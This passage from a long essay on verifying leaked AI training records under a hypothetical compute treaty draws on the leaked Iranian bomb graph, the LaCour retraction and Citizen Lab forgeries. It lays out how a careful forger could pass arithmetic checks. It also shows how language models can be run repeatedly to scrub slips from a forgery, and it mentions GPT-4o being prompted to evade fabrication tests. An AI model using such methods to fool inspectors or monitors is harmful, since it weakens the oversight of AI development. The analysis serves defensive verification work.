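The graph plotted two quantities against time. The energy curve gave the total energy released so far, which in any explosion starts at zero and levels off at the yield. The power curve gave the rate of release, which rises and then falls. The two are related like the water in a bath and the flow from the tap, so the area under the whole power curve has to equal the height that the energy curve reaches:

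yield = area under the power curve = average power × duration

An Inter Press Service report on the news site Common Dreams put the duration of the energy release at about 0.3 microseconds. Releasing 50 kilotons in that time takes an average power of about 170 million kilotons per second. A triangular pulse would peak at twice the average, or about 330 million. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress gave a similar peak of around 300 million, according to a passage from their article copied on the blog Informed Comment. The graph's peak was 17 trillion kilotons per second.

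Experts told the Associated Press (AP) that a bomb with the power shown in the graph would have a yield of nearly 2 million kilotons. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet bomb in 1961, had a yield of 57,000 kilotons. Three days after its original story, AP published *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, in which Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, called the figure "impossibly high" and diplomats conceded that the graph was flawed.

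This is the same kind of check as comparing a training run's GPU-hours with the size of its model. It took outside experts a day. Investigators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had also noticed the flaw soon after they received the graph in 2011, according to a senior diplomat who spoke to AP. But the check works only if someone does the multiplication. AP had consulted Albright before it published the graph, and its story reports his doubts about the yield but none about the two curves.

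### How large the error was

Published accounts disagree about the size of the error. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress, whose article exposed it, called it "nearly million-fold", but the two peak powers they gave differ by a factor of only 57,000. Common Dreams' *Fake AP Graph Exposes Israeli Fraud and IAEA Credulity* (2012) repeated the "nearly million-fold" figure. The Inter Press Service report published on Common Dreams put the error at four orders of magnitude, or roughly ten thousand times.

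Albright found a change of units that accounts for most of this. He told AP that the yield is around 50 kilotons if the power axis is in joules per 10 nanoseconds instead of kilotons per second. A kiloton is 4.184 × 10^12 joules, and a second contains 100 million intervals of 10 nanoseconds, so one kiloton per second equals 41,840 joules per 10 nanoseconds. A curve plotted in joules per 10 nanoseconds but labeled in kilotons per second is therefore 41,840 times too high.

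| Basis of the estimate | How many times too high |
|---|---|
| Wording of the physicists' article | Nearly 1,000,000 |
| Peak power of 17 trillion instead of 300 million | 57,000 |
| Yield of 2 million kilotons instead of 50 | 40,000 |
| Albright's change of units | 41,840 |

The best figure is therefore about 40,000, based on the peak of 406 million kilotons per second that Albright's units give. The two physicists' rougher estimate of 300 million gives 57,000. Their phrase "nearly million-fold" is about 17 times too high even by that estimate. It matches none of the published numbers and seems to be a slip.

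### Explanations for the flaw

Butt and Dalnoki-Veress concluded that the graph was either "slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax". They thought research scientists in a national programme were unlikely to make such a mistake. This is the weakest step in their argument. Their own slip suggests that experts can make such mistakes, and skilled teams have published impossible numbers in genuine AI papers.

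The senior diplomat, whom AP described as neutral on Iran's programme, had a different explanation. He said the IAEA suspected that Majid Shahriari, an Iranian nuclear scientist, had produced the graph and altered it so that government officials could understand it. One of the leakers also acknowledged that someone had manipulated the power axis, and he too blamed the Iranian scientist. Albright said this explanation "made sense". Inter Press Service pointed out that neither he nor the diplomats explained why an official would find a wrong unit easier to understand than the right one.

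Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, found the account too convoluted to repeat. In Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012), he wrote that he believed Iran had run a covert weapons programme until 2003 and expected documents of this kind to exist, but doubted that the graph was one of them. He also raised the possibility that "kT" meant Boltzmann's constant times temperature, a measure of energy at the scale of molecules, rather than kilotons. He considered this unlikely, but the caption, as AP translated it, did not mention a bomb.

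Kemp suspected that the graph's makers had adapted it from published work. The most likely source was a graph by Walter Seifritz, a retired Swiss nuclear engineer, in a journal article of January 2009. Both power curves are bell-shaped with a longer right-hand side. Seifritz's graph showed about 18 kilotons released in 0.1 microseconds, while the leaked graph showed 50 kilotons in 0.3 microseconds. The average power is almost the same, so stretching Seifritz's curve to three times its width at the same height would give a yield of about 54 kilotons. These durations are rough readings from crude drawings, so the match may be a coincidence. Similar curves were easy to find elsewhere. Thielmann, in *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?*, points to one in a US government handbook from the 1970s.

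Albright's change of units is some evidence that the curve came from a real calculation. Invented numbers would be unlikely to differ from the correct values by almost exactly the ratio of two sensible units. The evidence is not strong, because someone who tries enough combinations of units may find one that fits by chance. It also does not point to Iran, since a forger who ran a textbook calculation or copied a published curve could have mislabelled the axis just as easily as an Iranian scientist.

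### Albright and the physicists

In an online presentation in December 2012, Albright criticised Butt and Dalnoki-Veress' verdict as "particularly unsupported by any facts or analysis". He compared the leaked graph with one in a 1972 paper from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and found the shapes similar. The leaked graph therefore seemed to him consistent with the output of advanced computer programs. He also wrote that it was too early to say who had done the calculations or why.

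The two physicists replied in WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction*. They accepted that a change of units would correct the flaw, but said that the graph was still wrong as published and that careless labelling was also untypical of professionals. They then plotted the leaked graph and the Los Alamos graph on the same time axis. Power in the Los Alamos graph peaks after three to four "shakes", the 10-nanosecond units that weapons physicists use, which the two physicists would expect in a real explosion. The leaked curve takes about thirteen shakes to peak, which they considered too slow for a fission bomb of any yield.

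This objection is stronger than their original one because no change to the power axis can remove it. A stretched copy of a published curve would rise too slowly in this way, which fits Kemp's suspicion, but a crude simulation by an Iranian student or scientist would too.

Butt and Dalnoki-Veress also argued that no analysis of the graph's scientific content could show whether it was real or forged. Even a perfect match with the Los Alamos curve would not have helped, they wrote. An engineer in Tehran and a forger elsewhere could both have copied the same paper. Neither the error in the units nor its correction therefore settled whether the graph was authentic. In June 2014, *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* (Butt, 2014) again described the graph as either shoddy science or an amateurish forgery.

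Even a genuine graph would not have proved a violation. *AP's Pathetic Scaremongering About Non-Existent Iranian Bomb-Making* (2012) quotes more of the *Bulletin* article, in which the physicists say that an advanced student could have made the graph without knowing any secrets and that Iran's agreement with the IAEA did not forbid such calculations.

### What the IAEA did with the graph

The IAEA kept the graph as evidence although it knew about the flaw. In November 2011, a year before the leak, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) reported that two member states had supplied information about Iranian modelling studies from 2008 and 2009. These studies allegedly calculated the yield of a nuclear device, and the agency wrote that it had seen the results. The senior diplomat told AP that the leaked graph was among the material behind this passage. Yukiya Amano,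 the agency's director general, declined to confirm or deny this when asked in December 2012.

People inside the IAEA may have disagreed about the graph. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress cite *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012), in which Hibbs concluded from conversations that the agency had probably evaluated the graph before the leak and had discussed internally whether it was genuine.

According to the senior diplomat, the agency also had a spreadsheet, which it attributed to Shahriari, with the data needed to produce a yield of 50 kilotons. The spreadsheet would be valuable if it had reached the agency by a separate route or contained a simulation's inputs. But Butt pointed out that someone could have made it from the same data as the graph, and Kemp agreed that a mere list of the plotted points would mean nothing. Someone could likewise have made the specimen's log and invoice from the same data.

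### Why the IAEA believed other documents

The 2011 report relied much more on a different collection, which a member state had supplied and which the IAEA had known about since 2005. It contained over a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentations and engineering drawings, as well as videos, about alleged Iranian weapons work. Much of it concerned Project 111, an alleged effort to fit a new payload into a missile. The agency judged its information as a whole to be "overall, credible" and gave reasons that resemble consistency checks:

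- **Technical content.** The technical reports from Project 111 agreed with one another. The size and weight of bomb components in other information from member states also matched the payload in these reports.
- **Names.** The same people and organisations appeared across sources, and Iran confirmed that some of the names of people, places and organisations were real.
- **Dates.** The activities fell into the same periods in different sources.
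- **Separate sources.** More than ten other states supplied information such as travel and financial records. The agency added satellite images and its own interviews, and it confirmed by three routes that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

These reasons differ in strength. Real names prove little, because an intelligence service that wanted to forge Iranian documents would know them. The agreement among the Project 111 reports is better evidence, but they came in one collection, so a single team of forgers could have coordinated them. The match in dimensions would be stronger still if the figures came from separate sources, but the IAEA didn't name the states, so an outsider can't tell whether they did. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector whom Butt quotes, similarly complained that the sources for claims of more recent weapons work were impossible to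 evaluate. The best evidence is what the agency could confirm for itself, such as the expert's stay.

Iran replied that the Project 111 files were electronic and would have been easy to fabricate. The IAEA thought forgery unlikely because the files were so numerous, comprehensive and complex. That was a reasonable argument in 2011, but a forger can now use a language model to produce a thousand pages of technical letters and reports with little effort. Making all the numbers in them agree is still harder, so consistent numbers are now better evidence of authenticity than the volume of material.

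The leaked graph had almost none of this support in public. It was a single undated sheet with two inconsistent curves, and the material that might have backed it up remained secret.

The IAEA had rejected weaker documents before. Kelley recalls that in 2009 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, dismissed a two-page paper about alleged Iranian work on a bomb component. It had no clear source, date or chain of custody, and its style suggested that the writer wasn't a native Farsi speaker. In 1995 the agency received documents that seemed to show Iraq restarting its weapons programme, and quickly identified them as forgeries from mistakes in their language, dates and secrecy markings. Today a forger could use a language model to avoid most of the language mistakes. The agency could also send inspectors to check in Iraq, and later that year they confirmed that Iraq had not restarted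 its programme. Nobody could ask Shahriari about the graph, because assassins had killed him in 2010, the year before the IAEA received it.

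## How a careful forger could pass

A careful forger of training records can run an inspector's checks in advance, because the formulas for compute, failures and loss curves are in published papers, and chip datasheets and many rental prices are public too. Whoever made the leaked Iranian graph could likewise have avoided its flaw by doing the same multiplication as the two physicists who exposed it. Researchers have even spoofed published schemes for proving that a training run took place, although these schemes require much more evidence than a leaked folder contains. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen extra checks that might rule out such spoofs, including whether a model's performance follows a scaling law, but they say it is unclear which would be enough.

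A forger has several ways to pass, and the sections below take them roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

### Making the numbers agree

The specimen's forger can repair his folder by changing the duration from 30 to 66 days and adjusting the other figures to match.

| | Original record | Repaired record |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 30 days | 66 days |
| GPU-hours | 14.4 million | 31.6 million |
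| Invoice at $2 per GPU-hour | $28.8 million | About $63 million |
| Utilisation | 88% | 40% |
| Energy for the chips at full power | 10 gigawatt-hours | 22 gigawatt-hours |
| Interruptions to expect at Llama 3's failure rate | 288 | About 630 |
| Interruptions in the log | None | About 630 |

Both estimates of training compute now give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The utilisation is in the middle of the usual range, and the price fits a one-year contract from late 2024, when Nvidia had already sold millions of these chips. The run is still fictitious, but the repaired record passes the arithmetic checks and still shows four and a half times the compute the treaty allows.

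A careful forger's numbers may agree too well. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* compared readings from a real short-circuit experiment with readings from a program that a language model had written to imitate it. Instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with some error, so in real data the resistance never exactly equals voltage divided by current. The typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the real experiment and 5 × 10^−17 ohms in the generated data, which is about the size of a computer's rounding error.

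The repaired invoice has the same fault if it equals chips × hours × price to the dollar. A supplier's billing system and the training software count hours separately, and the bill may include spare servers or days of testing before the first training step. But exact agreement is suspicious only between separately recorded figures. DeepSeek's GPU-hours for the main stage of V3 were an exact multiple of its token count, probably because the company calculated one from the other.

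Genuine technical documents also contain mistakes. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected 384 inconsistencies from 353 machine-learning papers, and it makes a mistake in describing them. It gives the 29 papers with more than one inconsistency as 7.6%, which is 29 as a share of the 384 inconsistencies, when they are 8.2% of the 353 papers. A set of records with no mistakes is therefore slightly odd, but a forger can deliberately add some.

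### Staying inside the tolerances

Inspectors have to allow for large differences between honest runs. According to Baker and colleagues, the utilisation of AI chips ranges from under 1% to around 90% across different kinds of work, and about 50% is already common in training. Even within the narrower range of 20% to 60%, a forger could give the specimen's run any length from 44 to 132 days on the same chips, with a corresponding cost of $42 million to $126 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

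An inspectorate can't solve this by narrowing the range of accepted utilisation. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was 17% by one reasonable calculation, so even the present range would wrongly flag a run that outsiders consider plausible.

A checker can ask the reason for an unusual value, such as the network traffic that accounted for DeepSeek's low figure. A forger who picks an unusual value has to invent a cause that fits the rest of the record. He can avoid this by choosing ordinary values everywhere, but real runs are rarely ordinary in every respect. By definition, a genuine figure falls in the middle half of its usual distribution only half the time, so if five figures are independent, all five do so in about 3% of genuine records. Ordinary values throughout a record are a hint of forgery at best, because few of the figures are independent and a careful forger would vary his choices.

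### Saying little

The specimen's contradiction appears only when an inspector compares the configuration file with the log. The forger could have made a more convincing accusation with less work by sending only the log. Nobody could then have calculated the 88%, and at normal utilisation the log would still have implied a run at or above the treaty limit.

A forger who supplies less detail faces fewer checks, but an inspectorate can't treat brevity as a sign of forgery. Real leakers also send fragments, because every extra file increases the risk that their employer will identify them. They may also have had only a minute's access to a single screen.

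A missing document is easier to explain than a missing line in a configuration file. An engineer may never have seen the invoice, but the training software could not have started from a file with no learning rate. A forger can hide such gaps by sending a screenshot of only part of the file, though an honest source may also photograph a screen for safety.

If the source stays in contact, the inspectorate can ask for more detail. Someone who worked on the run should know which number format it used and what happened after a bad crash. A forger can calculate the number format but has to invent the crash story and remember it. This doesn't help with a source who sends one page anonymously and disappears.

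### Borrowing from real logs

The repaired record needs 630 believable interruptions, slow servers, and a loss that varies slightly from step to step. A forger could copy these irregularities from logs that several developers have published. But an inspector may find the original, especially since recent methods can recover a curve's data from a published plot.

A case from political science shows how this can happen. In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, reporting that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser improved voters' attitudes for more than a year. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, examined the data, which supposedly came from repeated surveys of 11,948 voters in Los Angeles County. Voters had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100. In the first survey the answers bunched around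 certain values, like 50, as real answers do, so Broockman suspected that the answers came from a different, real survey.

He thought of a national survey from 2012 to which LaCour had access. Its answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in LaCour's first survey, while six other sets used for comparison were clearly different. LaCour's later surveys looked like the first with random noise added. The changes followed a bell curve so closely that none of the thousands of respondents meaningfully departed from it, and the bunching had disappeared. Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was conclusive, but that a sample of the older survey plus artificial noise could explain all the patterns. Four days after they returned to the data, Green asked *Science* to retract the study.

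The copied data had realistic irregularities but matched their source. The added noise avoided that problem but was too regular. The forger of a training log faces a similar choice. If he copies the scatter of a published loss curve unchanged, an inspector can match it to the original, but if he alters it to suit a different model or number of tokens per step, the forger has to get the new scatter right himself.

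An inspector can match a forged record to its source only if they have the source. The 2012 survey wasn't generally available, and the researchers obtained it because an unrelated paper had posted a copy. A forger who works at an AI company could borrow data from logs that no outsider has seen.

### Running a smaller job

A forger can produce real irregularities, rather than copy them, by training a smaller model and presenting its log as that of a large run. This is cheap for loss curves, because the forger can train the same small model that an inspector would use to find the expected shape, and training it costs about $4.

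Effects that depend on the size of the run cost much more to reproduce. At $2 per GPU-hour and Llama 3's failure rate, a job one-hundredth the size of the repaired run would cost about $630,000 and have around six unexpected interruptions, while a job one-tenth the size would cost $6.3 million and have around 63. To observe all 630, the forger would have to pay for the whole run. He will probably invent most of the interruptions, and so face the difficulties of invented noise again.

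A real job also leaves traces outside the folder. The company that rented out the chips knows how many the customer used and for how long, and has a record of the payment. If the inspectorate finds this customer, it can see that the bill is too small for the job the folder describes.

A US criminal case shows what physical relabelling can involve. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that three people conspired to send restricted AI servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports the allegation that, after the real servers had left, one defendant and another person used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers to pass an inspection. The group allegedly reused the dummies to fool US Department of Commerce auditors. If the allegations are true, matching serial numbers are weak evidence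 that the right hardware is present. But the deception took people, equipment and time, and prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed it.

### Changing one field in a genuine record

The most dangerous forgery may consist almost entirely of genuine records. A forger could obtain the complete records of a lawful run of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP that a company finished before the treaty came into force, and change the dates so that the run appears to have taken place afterwards. Or he could keep the dates and replace the company's name with a competitor's.

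Nearly every physical check would pass, because the run really happened. The chips did the stated amount of work, the servers failed at the times logged, and the loss curve has the right shape and scatter. The equations include the numbers of chips, hours and tokens, but not who owned the chips, what year they ran or what the model was for. For example, if a treaty allowed large runs for medical research, changing "medical" to "military" in a project description would turn a lawful run into a violation without affecting any calculation.

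Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) documents forgeries of this kind. In October 2016 someone stole emails from David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government. CyberBerkut, a pro-Russian group, then published several of his documents without visible changes, along with one altered report. The original report described a project at Radio Liberty, an American government broadcaster, and listed 14 articles, while the altered version listed 24. Almost all of the ten additions were real articles, but they were unrelated to the project. The forger also removed references to Radio Liberty and adjusted the dates and totals, so that Satter seemed to be paying for a much wider campaign against the Kremlin.

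The forgers were less careful with documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, an American grant-maker. They added a row to a budget to suggest that the grant-maker funded the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation, but put a dollar amount in the column for the approval date. In another document they changed "news site" to "news sites" and left the "an" in front of it. Citizen Lab could identify the changes without such slips because Satter and the Open Society Foundations supplied the originals. Another website had also published unaltered copies of some of the foundations' documents.

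Comparison with the original is the best defence against a partly genuine record, but the accused may not have the original. Navalny's foundation could not produce the original budget because it belonged to someone else. Citizen Lab points out that the owner may be unwilling or forbidden to release the original, especially if the forger chose a sensitive document. An AI company would have the same reason to withhold a training log. If the forger has put a competitor's name on the log, the competitor can only say that it knows nothing about the run, which a guilty company would also say.

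A few physical details depend on time and place. Any midday slowdown in the log, for example, may come at the wrong hours for the new site. A run redated from 2024 to 2026 may have the wrong rental price or list software that its engineers would have replaced by then. A forger can correct some of these details, but each correction replaces a genuine figure with an invented one. A change of owner is harder to detect when both companies use the same chips in the same region, and a change of purpose may leave no physical trace.

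### Facts that a forger cannot calculate

A forger can calculate how many failures a training run should have, but not which server broke at 3:40 on a particular night. Details like that are useful for checking the records because no formula predicts them and because people who didn't supply the records also know them.

| Fact | Who holds it | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries and serial numbers | Chip and server makers, shippers, customs | Owner, chip type, number and earliest date |
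| Meter readings | Electricity supplier | Place, start, end and interruptions |
| Fault tickets (requests for repairs) | Data-centre operator, hardware supplier | Individual failures and replacements |
| Staff rosters | Employer, contractors | Names and shifts in the log |
| Payments | Banks, the supplier's accountants | Invoice, customer and date |

For example, a forger can use Epoch AI's rule of thumb to work out that the building would have used about 44 gigawatt-hours during the repaired run, but he can't work out when the power dipped. If the meter records consumption every half-hour, 66 days produce 3,168 readings, and 630 interruptions would leave a dip in about a fifth of them. Even if the building did run a large job at the time, each interruption the forger invents has only a one-in-five chance of matching a dip. The chance that 20 invented interruptions all match is 0.2^20, or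 about 1 in 100 trillion. A genuine log might not match perfectly, because clocks differ and the meter may miss short stops, but far more than a fifth of its interruptions should match.

Better measurements may become available. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external sensor that flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing prohibited training. But the sensor relies on recordings of permitted work, and it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts them.

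People also hold facts of this kind. Baker and colleagues list maintenance and security staff, and suppliers of chips and energy, among those who might know about an undeclared data centre. They add that an employee unaware of any violation may still know something that contradicts a company's declarations. The same people could contradict a forger. In the LaCour case, the researchers called the survey firm they believed had done the work. It had never heard of the project or employed the person they asked for, and it said it couldn't have carried out much of the recruitment the study described. That last statement is the most useful kind, because secrecy could explain why a firm hadn't heard of a project, but not how it did work beyond its abilities.

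These facts can expose only a forger who lacks access to them. A technician at the data centre could copy the fault tickets, and an intelligence service might steal the meter readings. The facts also help only if the record names a site, a supplier or a date, so a forger can avoid these checks by leaving those details out.

### AI models on both sides

Language models can search a folder for contradictions much faster than a person, but their reliability varies. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on academic papers with planted errors. The model found 3 of 6 errors when it checked papers one at a time and 18 of 30 in small batches. It found absurd insertions more often than plausible changes of meaning, which are closer to what a forger would write. In larger batches, it found only 4 of 144 and reported errors that were in none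 of the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel".

The researchers attribute the collapse to the larger workload, but batch size alone can hardly explain it, since the large batches had eight papers each and one of the small ones had seven. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed. They also cite a study in which the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. Newer models should do better, but forgers can use them too.

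A model that finds contradictions inside the folder probably helps the forger more than the inspector. Suppose his draft has ten slips, and each time he runs the model it finds 60% of those remaining, which he then fixes. After five rounds, about 0.1 slips would remain on average. In practice the model may miss the same slip every time, but an inspector with the same model would then miss it too. The forger can also discard any draft that fails. If a check catches 90% of drafts, he needs about ten attempts to get one that passes, and the inspector sees only that one. The invented medical datasets improved similarly once GPT-4o had instructions for evading the tests.

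The inspector does better with evidence that the forger has not seen, because the forger can't test his records against it, however good his own model is. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a model that compares medical reports with X-ray images. The model flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and only 0.6% of 262 consistent ones, so a warning was about 160 times as common when there was a real inconsistency. The researchers had trained it for this narrow task, and an AI model checking fault tickets and delivery notes would have a messier job.

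Once the forger has sent his folder he can't change it, while the inspectorate can test it again with better models, newly published logs or facts that emerge years later. This helps little if the inspectorate must decide within weeks. It can also lose the advantage by telling an anonymous source exactly why his record failed, because he can then correct the figures and send a new version under another name.

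## How an inquiry should weigh a pass or a failure

A pass is strong evidence that the records are genuine if forgeries nearly always fail, but almost no evidence if careful forgers can reliably pass. An inspectorate usually doesn't know how capable a forger it might be facing, so it has to allow for both possibilities.

### A worked example

Suppose that officials start with odds of 1 to 4 that a record is genuine, which is a probability of 20%. Suppose also that 90% of genuine records and 10% of careless forgeries pass the checks. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for training records. A pass is then nine times as probable for a genuine record as for a careless forgery, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

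new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A pass raises the odds that the record is genuine from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, so it lowers the odds to 1:36, a probability of about 3%. Counting gives the same answer for 100 such records, of which 20 are genuine and 80 are forged. Of the 26 that pass, 18 are genuine, and of the 74 that fail, 2 are.

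If every forger were careful, and careful forgeries passed 90% of the time, as genuine records do, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the result would not change the odds that the records are genuine. If only some forgers were careful, the ratio would fall between 1 and its value for careless forgers.

| Careful forgers, as a share of all forgers | Forgeries that pass | Chance that a record is genuine after a pass | After a failure |
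|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| A quarter | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Half | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Three-quarters | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| All | 90% | 20% | 20% |

A pass loses most of its value as evidence that the records are genuine once half of forgers are careful, but a failure remains strong evidence of forgery until nearly all of them are.

*Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* explains that a likelihood ratio alone measures the value of evidence only if the two hypotheses exclude each other and cover every possibility. "Genuine" and "made by a careless forger" don't cover every possibility. A forger may be careful, or may have relabelled another company's real log, which would pass physical checks as often as an honest record. An expert who compares a record only with careless forgeries will therefore overstate how strongly a pass suggests that the record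 is genuine.

An inquiry could also easily mistake a ratio of 9 for a 90% chance that the record is genuine. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, calls this error the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. If the starting odds were 1 to 99, the same pass would raise the probability only from 1% to 8%. The guidance tells experts to report how much better the findings fit one account than the other, and to leave the wider judgement to the court, which has the rest of the evidence. An inspectorate could divide the work in the same way, with engineers estimating the ratio and officials who know about the source and any other intelligence setting the starting odds.

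### Several checks on one record

*Honey authenticity*, a paper on reporting food tests, notes that three findings, each with a ratio of 5, multiply to 125 only if they are independent. A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a medical expert put the chance of two cot deaths in one family at 1 in 73 million. According to the Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark*, the expert had squared the odds of a single death. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected publicly because a shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely.

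Failed checks on training records also often share a cause. The specimen's chips had too little time to train the model, its GPU-hours imply too little electricity, and its bill is too small. These are one contradiction counted three times, and 8-bit arithmetic would explain all three. *Honey authenticity* suggests a cautious rule for such cases: count only one of two strongly correlated findings.

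Even checks that share no figures are linked by the skill of the forger. Suppose that half of all forgers are careful and that a record passes two separate checks. Each pass has a ratio of 1.8, so multiplying them gives 3.24 and a probability of 45%. But nine-tenths of the forgeries that passed the first check came from careful forgers, who will probably pass the next one too. The correct ratio for both passes together is:

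0.9² / (½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1²) = 1.98

The probability is therefore 33%, only two points higher than after one pass. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the same point about monitoring. A cheat with a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both, if the mechanisms are independent. The arithmetic checks are not independent, because a developer who uses a spreadsheet to make every figure agree can pass all of them.

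Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If a genuine record has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent checks, an inspectorate that rejected any record that failed even one check would reject about 41% of the genuine ones.

### Innocent reasons for a failure

A failure has at least six innocent explanations, and an inspector can test each of them.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
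|---|---|
| An efficiency gain unknown to outsiders | Ask what the company changed, and try the change on a small model |
| Undisclosed chips | Look for them in delivery records, and measure the speed of a sample |
| A new number format | Repeat the calculation for every format the chip supports |
| Details removed to protect the source | Ask which entries the source altered, and recalculate without them |
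| A copying slip | Look for one wrong digit or unit that explains several contradictions |
| An internal document that was wrong when written | Find out who wrote it and why, and compare it with later versions and automatic logs |

Number formats are the quickest to test and can have the largest effect. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's older A100 chip from 19.5 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion in 8-bit, a factor of 32.

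An unknown efficiency gain can explain a utilisation of 65%, but not one of 120%, because software cannot make a chip exceed its peak throughput. Such a gain can also explain a loss that seems too low for the compute. Harack and colleagues suggest testing this explanation with small runs of the developer's code, if the inspectorate can get the code.

Baker and colleagues suggest comparing an unknown chip with known ones or, for more precision, removing its layers and scanning the circuits. They would not rely on the manufacturer's figures alone, because the manufacturer might be helping the developer cheat.

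Sources may alter details for their own safety. If the specimen's source had shortened a 66-day run to 30 days to hide when he worked on it, the log would show the suspicious 88% utilisation. But the invoice would still list about 32 million GPU-hours unless he had changed that too. It lists 14.4 million, so an altered date in the log alone doesn't explain the contradiction.

An inspector who tries enough corrections will eventually get almost any record to pass. Changing the units on the leaked Iranian graph removed its contradiction, but nobody has satisfactorily explained how the error got there. An innocent explanation deserves more weight if it also predicts something the inspector hasn't checked. For example, if a copying slip caused the problem, another copy of the document should contain the right number.

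A failure is weaker evidence of forgery when genuine records fail more often. If all forgers are careless, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30% increases the chance that a failed record is genuine from 3% to 8%.

### Why expectations date quickly

AI research moved faster in 2026 than in the years that most published training logs describe, so an outside expert may judge a new run by old standards. In verification research, for example, Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that it would probably be difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it. In September 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reported 97% accuracy in separating training from other work on a single Nvidia H200, including for models that were new to its software. It also detected at least 99% of training disguised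 by three of the four methods tested. A laboratory test on one chip doesn't settle what a state could hide, but an expert who still relied on the 2024 view would be too pessimistic.

Companies also keep many of their methods secret, and Harack and colleagues warn that public techniques may lag far behind private ones. They suggest that a small group of experts with access to current methods could advise inspectors on what to expect. Without that access, experts may repeat the mistake of those who doubted DeepSeek-V3's figures, which appear genuine, because earlier models had needed more computation.

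Typical utilisation, failure rates, prices and losses go out of date, unlike the product of chips and hours or the peak speed of a known chip in a known format. An expert should therefore write down the date and source of every expectation used. If a record fails only because it differs from old experience, the inspectorate should treat the result as a reason to ask questions, not a sign of forgery.

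### An order of work

The inspectorate should start with the arithmetic, which takes a few hours and alerts nobody. A record that fails may still warrant an inspection. Suppose that officials consider a missed violation 30 times as bad as a needless inspection, and that a genuine record would mean a violation. They should then inspect whenever the chance that the record is genuine exceeds 1 in 31, or 3.2%. A failed record has a 2.7% chance of being genuine if all forgers are careless, but 4.8% if half are careful, so officials should inspect only if they think enough forgers are careful to push the chance above 3.2%.

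The next step is to ask the source questions that only a participant could answer, such as how the team recovered from a particular crash. Baker and colleagues suggest confirming people's identities partly by checking whether they have the knowledge expected of their role. The questions should be open, since an inspector who asks "Was it 8-bit?" has supplied the answer. They must also fit the source's claimed job, because a genuine source may be a cleaner or an accountant who knows nothing about number formats.

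The inspectorate can then seek records from suppliers, grid operators and data centres. It should compare these with details the source gave before anyone mentioned the outside records. If a company may soon delete its meter readings or repair tickets, the inspectorate should ask it earlier to keep them, even though this reveals some of what the inspectorate is looking into.

Inspection comes last because it costs the most and reveals the most. Baker and colleagues describe several stages for cases in which the evidence remains ambiguous:

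1. The inspectorate asks the company or its government for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It concentrates its ordinary methods on the suspicious site, for example by interviewing more staff or sampling more chips.
3. It asks for access that the agreement would not normally require, which might include letting people read the company's code.
4. In an extreme case, it demands that the company switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

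A shutdown would stop any violation on the declared chips, but at a high economic cost. An inspectorate should not order one just because a leaked folder has passed the arithmetic checks.

### Comparing declared work with chips and power

Inspectors can also test the company's own account of what its chips did. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips, check the company's register of their use and rerun parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The company passes if too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The chip-hours that declared work explains are:

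declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The utilisation that an inspectorate assumes can make an honest company look guilty. Suppose a company with H100s declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the limit in the hypothetical treaty. At 30% utilisation, the run took 8.4 million GPU-hours. An inspectorate that wants to avoid missing any hidden training might assume 60%, at which the run would have needed only 4.2 million. The other 4.2 million would look like enough for a second run of the same size. Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by assuming a utilisation that companies can achieve in practice, and by helping honest companies to reach it.

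Electricity readings seem to avoid this problem, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the clock speed and even the numbers that the chip multiplies, and the operator controls all of these. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most work that a cheat could hide:

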